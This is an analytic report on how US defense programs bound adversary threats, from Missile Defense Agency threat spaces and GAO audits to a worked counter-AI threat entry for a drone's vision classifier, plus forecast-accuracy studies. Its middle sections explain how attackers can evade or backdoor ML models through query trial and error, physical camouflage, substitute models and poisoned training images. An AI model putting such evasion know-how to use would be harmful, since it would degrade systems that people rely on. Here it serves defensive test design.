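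The agency uses intelligence assessments to select a set of threat models, which are computer representations of enemy missiles. It then combines their capabilities into ranges of parameters that it calls the "parametric threat space," which is almost literally an adversary bound, and assigns part of that space to each radar or interceptor as a design requirement. The real parameters are classified, but suppose, as a simplified example, that one enemy missile flies 3,000 km without decoys and another flies 1,000 km with six. A space that covers the full range of both parameters also contains a missile that flies 3,000 km with six decoys, which nobody has built yet.

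Designing for a space therefore offers some protection against missiles that analysts have not seen, but not against features missing from its parameters. If the space in the example covers only range and decoys, a missile that swerves in flight could lie well inside it and still get past the interceptor.

The agency tests against specific models chosen from this space, in coordination with testers and the military commands that will use the system. It also uses its threat models as the basis for the algorithms that pick out a warhead from decoys and debris. If a model gives decoys the wrong temperature, the interceptor's software may be designed to look for that temperature, and the decoys in the simulated attack will have it too. The interceptor would then pass the test because its software and the simulated attack contain the same mistake.

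### Designs that rested on old assessments

When GAO did its audit, the agency's latest assessments of six countries dated from 2014 to 2016. The agency had asked for new ones in 2016 and 2017 and expected them in 2019. Meanwhile, it used the old ones to make design decisions for some of its systems. GAO warned that those systems could have gaps in capability, but the public version of its audit does not name the systems or identify any resulting gap.

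The slow move to threat modules was partly to blame for the delays, because DIA lacked the resources to maintain the old documents, which were tailored to missile defense, alongside the new ones. Analysts also had far more to assess, as ballistic missile flight tests had risen from about 70 in 2005 to nearly 180 in 2016. The agency tried to fill the gap with one-off requests, which added to the analysts' workload and delayed them further.

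The agency also asked for new modules every year instead of every two years. This was sound reasoning, because a design based on last year's missiles is better than one based on those of three years ago. But two intelligence centers said the schedule was unrealistic with the staff they had, and the agency had not offered money for more. The agency also ranked its requests in two queues, one for reports on countries and one for detailed reports on individual missiles, of which it listed 119 in 2018. The same experts often worked on both and had no way to know which queue mattered more.

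### Who should choose the threat

A disagreement about authority underlay the delays. In May 2018 the Missile Defense Agency told GAO that it had the right to design threats as it saw fit for research, development and testing. It believed that intelligence agencies should provide the best information on enemy missiles promptly, but that it should not need their agreement on the parameters it assigned to each system. Some of its officials also doubted that intelligence analysts understood the limits of what a missile could do.

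Intelligence officials agreed that a builder of missile defenses has a legitimate need to explore threats beyond those anyone has observed. But they rejected the remark about their expertise and said that finding the bounds of a threat was what they did best. They also could not see the threat space, the parameters or the test cases, so they could not have pointed out errors in them. Officials from the Joint Staff, the test offices, the military commands and the contractors also worried that the agency was defining its own opponent.

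GAO largely sided with the intelligence officials, though it asked only that the agency show them its choices and get their input, not that they have a veto. It cited a 2008 publication by the Aerospace Corporation, a federally funded research center that had helped the agency with its models. The publication described pressure on the modelers to tailor the simulated enemy missiles to the defenses feasible at the time.

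The agency's case is good when the builder wants to add threats. If its engineers design against a missile that is harder to defeat than any the analysts foresee, the worst result is probably wasted money. The case is much weaker when the builder leaves out a threat, because the builder then benefits from an easier test and nobody outside can see the omission.

### Models that DIA could not validate

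Department policy required DIA to validate threat models that support acquisition decisions. The Missile Defense Agency had built many since 2004, but by 2019 DIA had validated none. The intelligence agencies had their own models, but these generally did not fit the missile agency's simulations and lacked the detail it needed. Intelligence officials said they did not have the staff to build enough models at that level of detail.

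The analysts said they could validate models built by others if they knew everything that went into them. The missile agency called that impractical because the analysts would have to sit beside its modelers during the work. JASON, a panel of scientists that advises the government, had recommended a very similar arrangement in 2010.

An analyst may estimate a decoy's temperature as a range and warn that the evidence is thin, but a simulation may need a single number. The modeler picks one, and the warning can easily get lost. Intelligence officials wanted to watch this step because, they told GAO, such judgments could make the defenses perform well or badly for reasons unrelated to the real threat.

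The independent test agency for missile defense also had trouble tracing threat models to intelligence assessments. In August 2018 the Army reported that it could certify only some of the models in a recent ground test, partly because it could not trace some others, though it had done so in other ground tests. A month later, the Missile Defense Agency told intelligence officials that every target, model and test could be traced to intelligence data. Its director seems to have been less confident. In an internal memorandum that April, he had criticized a culture that tolerated poorly vetted models.

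The department accepted all three of GAO's recommendations but objected that readers might conclude the agency did no validation. GAO replied that the agency's internal checks were not a comparable substitute for DIA's.

### What became of the recommendations

GAO now lists all three as implemented. The Missile Defense Agency and the intelligence agencies meet every quarter to compare the agency's ranked needs with the analysts' production plans. In 2023, intelligence officials said the meetings had significantly improved coordination. The Missile Defense Agency also worked with intelligence officials on the threat spaces for three programs, including the Next Generation Interceptor, a new weapon to defend the United States against long-range missiles.

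To deal with validation, the two sides signed a memorandum in May 2022 that created a permanent Joint Threat Modeling Program, which provides the process GAO had asked for. GAO's note on the recommendation still describes threat-representative models as something the program "will" produce, and gives no count of models that DIA has validated. DOT&E lists modeling gaps and validation for missile defense ground tests among TETRA's projects in fiscal 2025, so the work was evidently unfinished three years after the memorandum.

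Some of the old problems recurred with the new interceptor. In June 2024 GAO found that the agency had not fully followed orders to update the interceptor's threat requirements and report changes in the threat. The agency also planned to make major decisions using simulations that did not fully represent how the military would use the weapon. Several offices, including DOT&E and the missile defense test agency, doubted that the necessary simulations would be ready for ground tests in fiscal 2026, according to Defense News' *Next gen homeland defense interceptor plans are risky watchdog says* (2024).

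The department rejected four of GAO's five recommendations this time. It said that the threat requirements already covered the anticipated threat and that senior leaders must already be told promptly of any relevant change that exceeds the parametric threat space. Exceeding that space therefore triggers a warning, much as breaching a critical intelligence parameter does, and the two warnings have the same blind spot. The Pentagon's acquisition chief later ordered the agency to give intelligence analysts indicators to monitor for the interceptor program. The agency did so in early fiscal 2025, and GAO closed that recommendation and the others as implemented.

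The simulations took longer to fix. Sherman (2025) reported in *DOT&E warns of key missile defense assessment gap as MDA pulls funding* that the Pentagon's chief tester saw gaps in the tools for assessing new interceptors, as enemy missiles, electronic warfare and countermeasures grew more sophisticated. In its fiscal 2027 budget submission, the Missile Defense Agency roughly tripled its five-year request for modeling and simulation, an increase of about $100 million a year.

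## What would a bound on counter-AI capability have to specify?

The Missile Defense Agency could express its threat space as ranges of numbers because a missile's speed, range and radar signature do not depend on the system defending against it. Once analysts know these figures, they can give them to every program that may have to shoot the missile down. An attacker of a machine-learning component is harder to describe. A sheet of plywood does nothing to a radar and little to a gunner's eyes, but its effect on the drone depends on the drone's model, and the enemy's chance of discovering that effect depends on what he knows about the model.

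Analysts use "counter-AI" for measures that make an opponent's AI fail. To bound an enemy's counter-AI capability, they have to describe the enemy's relation to one particular weapon. A shared threat module can list which armies own lasers, but an estimate of what those armies know about the drone's AI model belongs in the drone's own VOLT report.

### Goal, knowledge, access, trials, means and time

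*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), provides most of the vocabulary. It classifies attacks by the stage of the model's life at which they happen and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

An analyst should state the attacker's goal, which may be to stop a system from working in time, to make it give wrong answers, or to learn something secret about the model or its training data. If the goal is wrong answers, the analyst should also state whether any wrong answer will do. An enemy who only wants his tanks to survive succeeds if the drone mistakes them for barns, but if he wants it to attack a friendly truck, he needs one specific mistake, which is usually harder to produce.

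An attacker's knowledge of a model ranges from "white-box," where he knows the training data, design and settings, to "black-box," where he knows almost nothing. "Gray-box" covers everything between, such as knowing the design but not the parameters, the numbers the model learned in training. Researchers study white-box attacks mainly to see how a system holds up in the worst case.

The NIST taxonomy describes an attacker's access as six capabilities. He may control some of the training data, their labels, the model, its source code, or the inputs it receives in use, or he may be able to submit queries and see the answers. The enemy always controls some of the inputs to a weapon like the drone, because its camera looks at his tanks.

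The number of trials matters because an attacker who knows nothing about a model can still work by trial and error. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent attack methods usually need fewer than 1,000 queries. Some use the model's confidence scores, while others need only its final answer. An enemy with a copy of the model might make 1,000 queries in a few minutes. Without a copy, he gets one query per drone attack and learns only whether the drone dived.

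Physical means are the materials and equipment the adversary can use. Researchers have misled face recognition with printed eyeglass frames and a road-sign classifier with black and white stickers. Object detectors, which have to locate things in a scene as well as name them, are harder to fool. A physical disguise must also keep working as the distance, angle and light change, so one that works on a computer screen may not work in the field.

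The NIST taxonomy does not include time to adapt, presumably because a researcher can revise a digital attack in an afternoon. An army has to notice what works, find the boards and fit them to several hundred tanks. If the army takes two months, the drone's developers may be able to keep up by retraining the model, but they probably can't if it takes a week.

These attacks do not require much skill. In one case that Vassilev and colleagues describe, researchers examined 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 that attackers had altered to deceive it. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images rather than using the optimization methods common in the research literature. A threat entry that covers only sophisticated attackers would omit them.

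### Why a single threshold won't work

Suppose one army has captured an intact drone. Its engineers can run the drone's model as often as they like, but its crews have only paint and boards. Another army has never seen the drone up close, but has lasers and powerful lamps to point at the sky.

The two armies can't be ranked by strength, because their attacks call for different defenses. One army's engineers can study the captured drone to find a paint pattern that defeats its particular model, though retraining the model might make the pattern useless. The other army's crews don't need to know which model the drone uses, because laser glare can hide a tank from any of them. A filter on the lens might help against the lasers, but it wouldn't help against the paint.

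For a given goal, an attacker can be described by his knowledge, access, trials, means and time. Attacker A is at least as strong as attacker B if he has at least as much of all five. He can then do anything B can, so a test against A's best attack also covers B. But when each has more of something, as with these two armies, a test against one does not cover the other. The adversary bound therefore has to be a set of attackers. Analysts can define the set by naming its strongest members, of which there may be several.

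Analysts also have to decide whether the bound includes combinations of capabilities. If they state a separate maximum for each dimension, the bound includes an enemy who has both the captured drone and the lasers, just as a missile defense threat space can include a missile that combines the longest range with the most decoys. If they list only the two armies, the bound excludes that enemy. He is more dangerous than either army because he can use the captured model to work out which kind of light disturbs it most. Designing for him costs more, and he may never exist. But allies do share captured weapons, so analysts who leave him out should record their assumption that the capabilities won't be combined.

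Researchers already measure some attacks on a single scale, the size of the change to the image. They often treat an image as a list of pixel brightnesses between 0 and 1 and define the size of a change as the square root of the sum of the squared differences in brightness. A method called randomized smoothing adds random noise to many copies of an image and takes the model's most common answer. For some images, its users can then prove that no change below a certain size will alter that answer.

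Such a proof is useful, but it covers only changes much smaller than those a board can make to an image. Suppose the proof holds for changes up to size 1, and a board changes 1,000 pixels by 0.3 each. The size of that change is 0.3 × √1,000, or about 9.5. To stay within the limit, the board could change those pixels by only about 0.03 each, which a person would barely notice. Researchers concentrate on small changes partly because they want attacks that people can't see, but a tank crew has no reason to care whether a person can see the board.

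A system that resists one kind of attacker also may not resist another. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, warned the Air Force that an enemy can still use camouflage, concealment or deception against an AI-based system with strong cyber defenses.

Even after everyone agrees on the set of attackers, testers can underestimate them. Vassilev and colleagues describe how researchers repeatedly published defenses that had held against weak attacks, and that others then broke with stronger ones. In one study, a team designed attacks for 13 specific defenses and got past all of them. A test team that runs a downloaded standard attack against the drone has therefore tested much less than the bound covers. The team has to design its attack around the drone's own defenses, as an adaptive adversary would.

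### What the test manual requires

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101*, which took effect in December 2024, covers operational and live-fire tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Live-fire testing began with shots at real vehicles, but the department now also uses the term for cyber and electronic attacks. The manual's short paragraph on live-fire tests requires them to include "counter-AI techniques, data poisoning, interrogation, evasion, and extraction." Testers must also consider the wider range of places where an attacker could reach the data, the model and the sensors.

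The paragraph doesn't specify how strong any of these attacks should be, including how much of the training data the attacker can poison, how many queries he gets, what he knows, or what materials he has. One team could show the drone ten blurred photographs of tanks, another could spend a month with a copy of the model and a workshop, and both could report that they had included evasion.

The definitions leave more room for doubt. The Department of Defense glossary defines interrogation as querying an AI system to obtain information, which matches NIST's idea of query access. The glossary has no entry for "counter-AI," so the phrase could be a heading for the other four items or a separate fifth one. It defines extraction as retrieving information or features from data with AI techniques, which is a routine step in data analysis. In the NIST taxonomy, model extraction means obtaining secret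 information about a model, which is presumably what the department intended. A contractor who followed the glossary literally could satisfy the requirement without checking whether an enemy could copy the model.

DoD's companion manual on survivability is much more specific about other attacks. Cyber testers must try every starting position that applies to the system, from an attacker with no access to one with both physical and virtual access, which is close to a bound in the form of a set. For electronic attack, testers report the jamming-to-signal ratio at which the attack takes effect, which is a threshold. For AI and machine learning, the instruction in the corresponding table is to "consider adversarial AI/data attacks," and the only example is data poisoning.

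The manual can reasonably leave the attacker's strength unspecified, because it covers every AI-enabled system, from a maintenance planner to a missile, and can't set one strength for all of them. The department directs testers to the general survivability rules, which require them to use the latest intelligence, so the strength should come from the threat assessment. But relying on the assessment works only if it describes what the attacker knows, what he has and how fast he can adapt.

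The manual also has a limited scope. It concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labeled examples, as the drone's classifier did. It excludes generative AI, which produces text or images, and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, although it still directs planners to account for hallucinations, mainly a problem with generative models. If the drone's developers used reinforcement learning to train its flight behavior, the general test rules and Directive 3000.09 would still apply to that behavior, but the paragraph on counter-AI techniques would not.

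The department promised to update the manual when test methods for the excluded types mature, but it doesn't appear to have published a revision. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), published in February, also leaves generative AI and a fuller treatment of reinforcement learning to later releases. The department's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), published in September, includes adversarial testing among its recommended methods. Both guidebooks give advice on developmental tests and don't change the manual's requirements for operational tests.

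### A threat entry for the drone

The drone in the running example is what armies call a loitering munition. An analyst could write the counter-AI entry in its VOLT report like this:

| Dimension | Enemy armored brigades, 2033 to 2043 | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Prevent the drone from recognizing tanks; any wrong answer will do | High |
| Knowledge | Knows that the drone uses a daylight camera; has wreckage, but no working copy of the model | Moderate |
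| Access | Controls the appearance of his own vehicles; has no control over training data, source code or the model | Low |
| Trials | Observes about 40 drone attacks a month and sees only whether each drone dives | Moderate |
| Physical means | Paint, nets, boards, sheet metal and decoys, but no lasers or lamps | Moderate |
| Time | Needs 60 days to find a new cover and fit it to most tanks in a brigade, falling to 50 days by 2043 | Low |

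All the figures are invented, and real ones would be hard to find. In January 2025 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk military research, announced a program to develop red-teaming methods for battlefield AI (Sherman 2025, *DARPA aims to develop new framework for operational testing of AI-enabled systems*). In a notice quoted in The Debrief's *AI Battlefield Systems*, DARPA described the operational security risks of such systems as "largely unknown."

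Forty trials a month can be enough for this enemy, far fewer than the 1,000 queries of a digital attack, because he doesn't need the change to be invisible. Suppose one in ten of the covers his crews might build makes the drone miss nine times in ten, and the rest do nothing. He puts 20 different covers on empty tanks and waits until two drones have passed over each. A tank with a useless cover survives both passes about once in 1,000 times (0.03²), so if a tank survives both, its cover almost certainly works. The chance that he finds at least one good cover in the month is 1 − (1 − 0.1 × 0.9²)²⁰, or about 82 percent. If fitting it to the brigade takes another month, he needs the 60 days in the entry.

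#### Two critical intelligence parameters

The enemy's speed has a natural threshold, unlike plywood. Let T be the number of days the enemy needs to find and fit a new cover, and R the number of days the army then needs to collect images, retrain the model and send out the update. The drone misses 3 percent of tanks during T and 90 percent during R, and then the cycle repeats. Over a long campaign, the average miss rate is (3T + 90R)/(T + R) percent.

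Suppose R is 21 days and the army can accept an average of 30 percent against an enemy who keeps changing his covers. The average is about 26 percent when T is 60 days, about 29 percent when T is 50 days, and 30 percent when T is about 47 days. The program can therefore set the CIP as the enemy's ability to find a new cover and fit it to most tanks in a brigade in fewer than 47 days. Analysts could estimate this from how quickly he has fitted other equipment, such as nets or cages, to his vehicles.

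The other CIP is breached if the enemy has a working copy of the drone's model. This is an event rather than a number, but the Department of Defense defines a CIP as a threat "capability or threshold," so it should qualify. With a copy, the enemy could search for covers on a computer and might find one in a day instead of a month. T would fall from 60 days to about 31, and the average miss rate would rise to about 38 percent. Losing a single intact drone could therefore breach both CIPs.

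The 47-day threshold depends on the army's retraining time as well as on the enemy. T has to be at least 2.2 times R to keep the average below 30 percent. If budget cuts stretch retraining from 21 days to 30, the threshold rises to 67 days, and an enemy who needs 60 would breach it without having changed anything. The intelligence center would not notice unless the program manager told it about the delay. The calculation also assumes that the enemy starts looking for his next cover only after the update arrives. If he keeps a spare design in reserve, T shrinks to the time he needs to fit it.

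#### Test conditions

The entry translates fairly directly into a test. Testers give a team playing the enemy some drone wreckage, public images of tanks, and the materials on the list. The team gets 40 drone passes over 30 days and learns only whether each drone dived. It then puts its best cover on ten tanks, and testers fly 200 passes against them. The measured miss rate replaces the assumed 90 percent. Next, the developers receive images of the cover, and testers measure how long they take to update the model and how well the update works. The measured time replaces the assumed 21 days. A second round would show whether good covers become harder to find after the model has seen a few.

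A separate trial could show how much harm losing a copy of the model would do. Under Manual 5000.101, the program manager must give testers access to the training data and the model's technical specifications, and testers are to work with the manager on contract terms for obtaining the trained parameters. The stated purpose of those terms is to let testers check the developer's results, but the same files would also let a test team act as a white-box enemy. A poor result would show how much the army depends on keeping the model secret, not that the drone had failed within its bound.

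The manual requires testers to include data poisoning, even though the threat entry gives the enemy no control over training data. The testers could tamper with one training image in 1,000 and retrain the model, but nothing in the entry supports choosing that figure over one in 100. If the drone passed, the test would show only that it had withstood an amount of poisoning the testers chose.

#### An attack outside the bound

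Suppose someone at a company that supplies training images alters a few so that the model learns to ignore any vehicle with a certain marking. Years later, the enemy paints that marking on its tanks. Vassilev and colleagues call this a backdoor attack and note that, in the research literature, only backdoor attacks require control over both the training data and the inputs the model receives in use. Under the entry, the enemy controls what the camera sees but not the training data, so the entry doesn't cover this attack, and the drone could do well in every trial above and still ignore every marked tank.

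The analyst had only low confidence in the line that excludes this attack. A commander can see that and decide how much it worries him if the test report reproduces the entry, but not if the report says only that the drone withstood counter-AI techniques.

### What the enemy has captured or stolen

Most lines in the entry describe what the enemy builds, buys or practices, but the enemy's knowledge of the model depends partly on what information the United States has failed to protect. An analyst who studies only the enemy's armored brigades could get every other line right and still not know that a spy had copied the model from a contractor's server. The bound therefore also relies on counterintelligence.

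The technology targeting risk assessment (TTRA) is the assessment closest to this problem. The Department of Defense's guidebook describes it as a country-by-country assessment that quantifies the risks to a program's critical information, to advanced technologies, and to places such as laboratories, factories and test ranges. According to the Defense Acquisition University's *Critical Program Information Risk Assessment*, programs need one at Milestone A, before the risky technologies have matured. The drone's model probably doesn't exist at that point, but the threats to critical information are supposed to be reviewed every year, so later versions of the TTRA could cover the model.

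The TTRA mainly serves people who protect secrets. Under the Department of Defense's *DoDI 5000.83* (2020), science and technology managers and engineers manage the risks from foreign intelligence collection and reverse engineering, partly through the program protection plan. The guidebook's table of intelligence products appears to link the TTRA to that plan but not to the test plan, and to list no TTRA for urgent purchases or rapid prototypes, the pathways a cheap drone is most likely to take. A tester could therefore receive a threat entry that assumes a black-box enemy without seeing the assessment of whether that assumption is safe.

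Protection specialists may assume the opposite. To decide how strongly to protect a component, they estimate its exposure, the chance that an enemy will obtain the weapon through battlefield loss or export. DAU tells programs to assume export-level exposure, the highest level, by default. One program office could therefore design its tamper protection for an enemy who can examine an intact drone and test its classifier against an enemy who has only wreckage. The two assumptions are compatible if the protection reliably destroys the model. Somebody should test whether it does and use the result to fill in the "knowledge" line.

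The enemy is likely to capture a munition eventually. Suppose each launch carries a 1 percent chance that the drone fails to explode and lands intact enough for the enemy to extract the model. After 300 launches, the chance that the enemy has at least one such drone is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 percent. At ten launches a day, that takes a month. "No working copy of the model" could be a sound estimate for the first week of a war but a poor one by the second month, so the entry should state how long the estimate is likely to remain valid.

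Some useful knowledge falls outside the program's critical information. DAU notes that algorithms can qualify, but that a system's weaknesses and unmodified commercial products do not. Other security rules may still keep a list of weaknesses secret. But if the developers started from a public vision model and retrained it on pictures of tanks, the enemy can download the same model, retrain it on his own pictures and look for covers that defeat it. Vassilev and colleagues describe how attacks designed on such a substitute often work on the original too, partly because different models learn similar boundaries between categories. The enemy would then gain some of the benefit of a captured drone without capturing or stealing anything.

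Theft by espionage is harder to date than capture, because copying a file leaves the original in place, while a captured drone is missing from the inventory. Counterintelligence officers may discover the theft years later or never, so they can seldom say with high confidence that an enemy does not have the model.

One way to avoid depending on their answer is to assume that the enemy knows everything. Cryptographers routinely do this when they publish a cipher's design and keep only the key secret. A vision model has no equivalent of the key, and Vassilev and colleagues point out that no comparable security proofs exist for the machine-learning methods in wide use. Training a model on examples of attacks makes it more resistant, but usually makes it less accurate on ordinary images. If every drone had to withstand a white-box enemy, the army might have to reject all of them, including some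 that would work well until the enemy obtained a copy of the model. Testing against attackers with and without the copy would give commanders two miss rates, but they would still need counterintelligence officers to tell them which one applied.

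## How well has intelligence anticipated the threats that weapons later met?

The threat entry for the drone includes a forecast that in 2043 an enemy brigade will need 50 days to change its camouflage. No one can check that forecast yet, but researchers have checked thousands of older ones, some by intelligence analysts and some about technology.

### Forecasts about the coming year

The most thorough public evidence on the accuracy of intelligence analysts comes from Canada. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored 1,514 forecasts about the Middle East and Africa that 15 government analysts wrote between March 2005 and December 2011. The analysts gave a probability for each forecast. In one report, for example, they gave a 1 in 10 chance that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war within six months. Outside experts later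 determined what had happened.

The analysts put the probability on the correct side of one half in 94 percent of cases. Mandel and Barnes also calculated the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, counting an event that happens as 1 and one that doesn't as 0. Lower scores are better. An analyst who gives an event a 90 percent chance scores 0.01 if it happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. The Canadian analysts averaged 0.074. A forecaster who always gave the overall rate at which the events happened would have scored 0.240. The analysts erred mainly by being too cautious, giving probabilities closer to one half than their knowledge justified.

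Mandel and Barnes left out about 16 percent of the original forecasts because they used words such as "could" that were too vague to convert into a number, and about a fifth of the rest because their outcomes were ambiguous. When they counted the vague forecasts as fifty-fifty predictions, the average score rose only to 0.097. Their follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, covered 2,013 forecasts that analysts had expressed in words such as "likely," and found similar results. It also tested whether the analysts did well only because the questions were easy, and found no support for that explanation.

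These are good results, but a threat assessment for a weapon is much more demanding. The Canadian forecasts looked ahead about a year at most, while the drone's engineers need forecasts sixteen years ahead. Most of the published examples concern what governments will do in wars and alliances, not what their engineers will be able to build. Mandel and Barnes also excluded conditional forecasts, of the form "if X happens, Y is likely," which made up 15 percent of the judgments in the reports. A forecast of an enemy's reaction to a new weapon takes this form, such as "if the army fields the drone, tank crews will cover their tanks."

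### Forecasts about technology in ten years or more

Studies of technology forecasts cover time horizons closer to those that weapons acquisition requires. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) tested nine attributes of a forecast and found that only method and time horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) reports that about 38 or 39 percent of that study's forecasts for the next ten years succeeded, but only 14 percent of those for eleven years or more.

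A forecast counted as correct if the event happened within 30 percent of the forecast's horizon, before or after the predicted date. A forecast in 2027 that tanks will carry anti-drone covers in 2043 has a horizon of sixteen years, so it would be correct if the covers appeared between about 2038 and 2048. Long forecasts therefore had a wider window than short ones, yet they failed more often. The rule also treats early and late arrivals alike, although a five-year error could ruin the drone only if the covers appeared early.

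In a larger study prepared for the Pentagon in 2012, the same research team had extracted 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents and checked 1,055 of them against later events, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026). Short-term forecasts again did better than longer ones, and forecasts based on numerical trends did better than those based on opinion. Experts were good at picking events that would eventually happen, but trend data gave better dates. Analysts can plot a trend in the transmitting power of enemy radars, but they have no trend data for the use of plywood, so they would have to rely on experts, who might correctly expect it but get the date wrong by a decade.

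Kott and Perconti, who both worked at the US Army Research Laboratory, reached a more encouraging result. They took 81 predictions about ground warfare in 2020 from five 1990s sources, including a novel by an Army intelligence officer, and had ten senior Army scientists grade their accuracy from 0 to 1. The average grade was 0.76. One prediction was that swarms of loitering munitions would destroy ground targets, so some forecasters had anticipated weapons like the drone about twenty years ahead.

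Much of the gap between 14 percent and 0.76 comes from the scoring. Kott and Perconti gave full marks if a technology had been built and tested by 2020 in any developed country, however early it arrived, and partial marks if it did some of what the forecaster described. They also removed qualifiers, so "possible if research succeeds" became a plain prediction. This test is reasonable for a research manager deciding which technologies to fund, but an engineer who has to know what a particular enemy will field, and when, needs a test closer to the stricter rule.

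The evidence that accuracy keeps falling as the horizon lengthens is weaker. Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, analyzed 423 forecasts with horizons of ten years or more and found no significant difference in accuracy between horizons of ten years, 11 to 20 years, and more than 20 years. Her sample had no shorter-term forecasts for comparison, and it covered subjects such as population and energy as well as technology.

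Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organization that commissioned her study, advised against drawing major conclusions from it. The organization's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* objects that old forecasts are often vague and rarely come with probabilities, and that the scoring could produce odd verdicts. In 1975, for instance, a forecaster accurately described the antennas that deep-space stations would have in 1985, but the analysts marked the forecast as 13 years wrong because the stations already had those antennas in 1972.

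All these studies grade only the predictions that forecasters made and ignore developments they never mentioned. For an adversary bound, this limitation matters more than the scoring rules, because a single omission can make the bound fail. An analyst who predicts only camouflage nets gets full marks when nets appear, even if plywood then defeats the drone. A high score on the listed threats therefore gives little indication of how many are missing.

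### What American agencies have checked

American intelligence agencies have tried to grade their own work since the 1950s. *How Good Is Your Batting Average?* (Marchio, 2016) describes nearly 150 "validity studies" they completed between 1955 and 1962 on national intelligence estimates, the agencies' joint assessments for senior leaders. The reviewers judged most of the main conclusions sound, but they gave no percentages, and Marchio found no standard method for reaching these judgments.

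CIA's *1967's Estimative Record*, written in 1972, reviewed the most important estimates of five years earlier. It found that broad judgments about future capabilities had generally held up, as had judgments about specific capabilities that already existed in 1967. Predictions of specific future capabilities and force levels were "a more chancy business," sometimes exactly right and sometimes far off. Marchio also reports that estimates looking two or three years ahead were more accurate than those looking three to ten years ahead. Weapon designers need forecasts of specific capabilities ten years or more ahead, and both findings suggest that such forecasts are less reliable.

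Abbot Smith, who ran much of the early grading, came to doubt that anyone could do it properly. In *On the Accuracy of National Intelligence Estimates* (1969), he tried to explain why he could never satisfactorily answer people who asked how accurate the estimates were. According to Marchio, Smith put the number of judgments to check at about 25,000 and thought many were too easy to be worth counting. A forecast can also prevent the event it describes. If analysts warn that a spy is likely to steal the drone's model, the army may protect the model so well that the theft never happens, and a scorekeeper would mark the warning as wrong. Analysts quoted by MITRE, a nonprofit research organization, make the same objection to measuring accuracy at all.

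The objection has some force, but it applies to some forecasts more than others. An American warning can change how the United States guards a file, but it has much less effect on how much power a foreign radar transmits. Evaluators could start by scoring forecasts of characteristics like radar power.

Mandel and Irwin (2021) note in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* that most intelligence organizations do not track their accuracy. But Marchio reports that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the American agencies, now evaluates key judgments systematically every year. Michael Morell, a former acting director of the CIA, has compared his agency's results to fielding percentages in baseball, which are usually well above 90 percent. Outsiders can't tell how hard the questions were without the underlying forecasts.

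None of these reviews graded VOLT reports or their predecessors, and GAO's audits of those reports did not check whether the forecasts came true. DIA is in a good position to check. The period covered by 20-year forecasts from the early 2000s has now ended, and many of those forecasts give ranges, speeds and numbers of weapons that DIA could compare with what adversaries have today. Until such a comparison is published, the best evidence about particular weapons comes from wars.

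### Patriot in 1991

The US Army designed the Patriot air defense system for a war in Europe. According to GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), the Patriot's original targets were Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about twice the speed of sound. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews in Saudi Arabia and Israel used it against Iraqi ballistic missiles that arrived at about five times the speed of sound.

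In the 1980s the Army began to modify Patriot to counter the short-range ballistic missiles that the Soviet Union could fire at bases in Europe. It first changed the software, then developed an interceptor with a better fuze and warhead. The new interceptor was only just entering production when Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990.

Iraq's main missile, the al-Husayn, was a modified Soviet Scud. Iraqi engineers had roughly doubled its range, from about 300 km to about 600 km, by adding fuel and making the warhead lighter. The longer range was known because Iraq had fired the missile at Tehran in 1988. But the modified missiles were badly built, and many broke up as they reentered the atmosphere. The warhead then fell in an irregular spiral among pieces of the missile that looked like targets on radar, so Iraq had accidentally produced the equivalent of a maneuvering warhead with decoys.

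There is still dispute over how much this reduced Patriot's success. The Army eventually claimed success in more than 70 percent of engagements in Saudi Arabia and more than 40 percent in Israel. Theodore Postol, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, studied television footage and argued that the true rate was far lower, perhaps close to zero. GAO reviewed the Army's evidence later in 1992 and found that only about 9 percent of engagements had the strongest kind of evidence that a warhead was destroyed. For most of the rest, the Army had collected too little data to show whether Patriot had succeeded.

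The best-known Patriot failure of the war came instead from a software error. On February 25, 1991, an Iraqi missile hit a barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 American soldiers. The battery there had been running for more than 100 hours, and a small rounding error had accumulated until its clock was off by about a third of a second. The radar therefore searched for the missile in the wrong part of the sky, and the battery never fired. This would have happened even if the missile had flown exactly as intelligence analysts predicted. The designers had wrongly assumed that Army crews would move the system often and run it for only a few hours at a time.

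### Satellite-guided weapons in Ukraine

The Excalibur is an American artillery shell that steers itself to a target using signals from GPS satellites. Those signals are so faint at the ground that a fairly low-power transmitter nearby can drown them out. The shell must then rely on its internal motion sensors, whose errors grow during flight.

Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, told a House subcommittee in March 2024 that Excalibur hit its targets about 70 percent of the time when Ukraine first used it, but only about 6 percent of the time six weeks later, after Russian forces had adapted their jamming. The average number of shells needed per hit therefore rose from between one and two to about 17. In May 2024 the *Washington Post*, citing confidential Ukrainian assessments, reported that the hit rate had fallen below 10 percent over a period of months and that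 Ukraine had stopped using the shell. The two accounts describe a similar drop but differ on how fast it happened. Because the assessments are confidential, outsiders can't check how many shells they cover, or how many missed for other reasons, such as a target that had moved.

American planners had known for decades that an enemy could jam GPS. In 2005, the Air Force began launching satellites with M-code, a military signal that is harder to jam. A January 2011 law required most GPS equipment the Pentagon bought after fiscal year 2017 to be able to receive M-code, though it allowed waivers. The Pentagon was still working to fit M-code receivers to its weapons when Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022.

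### Unforeseen, too fast, or ignored

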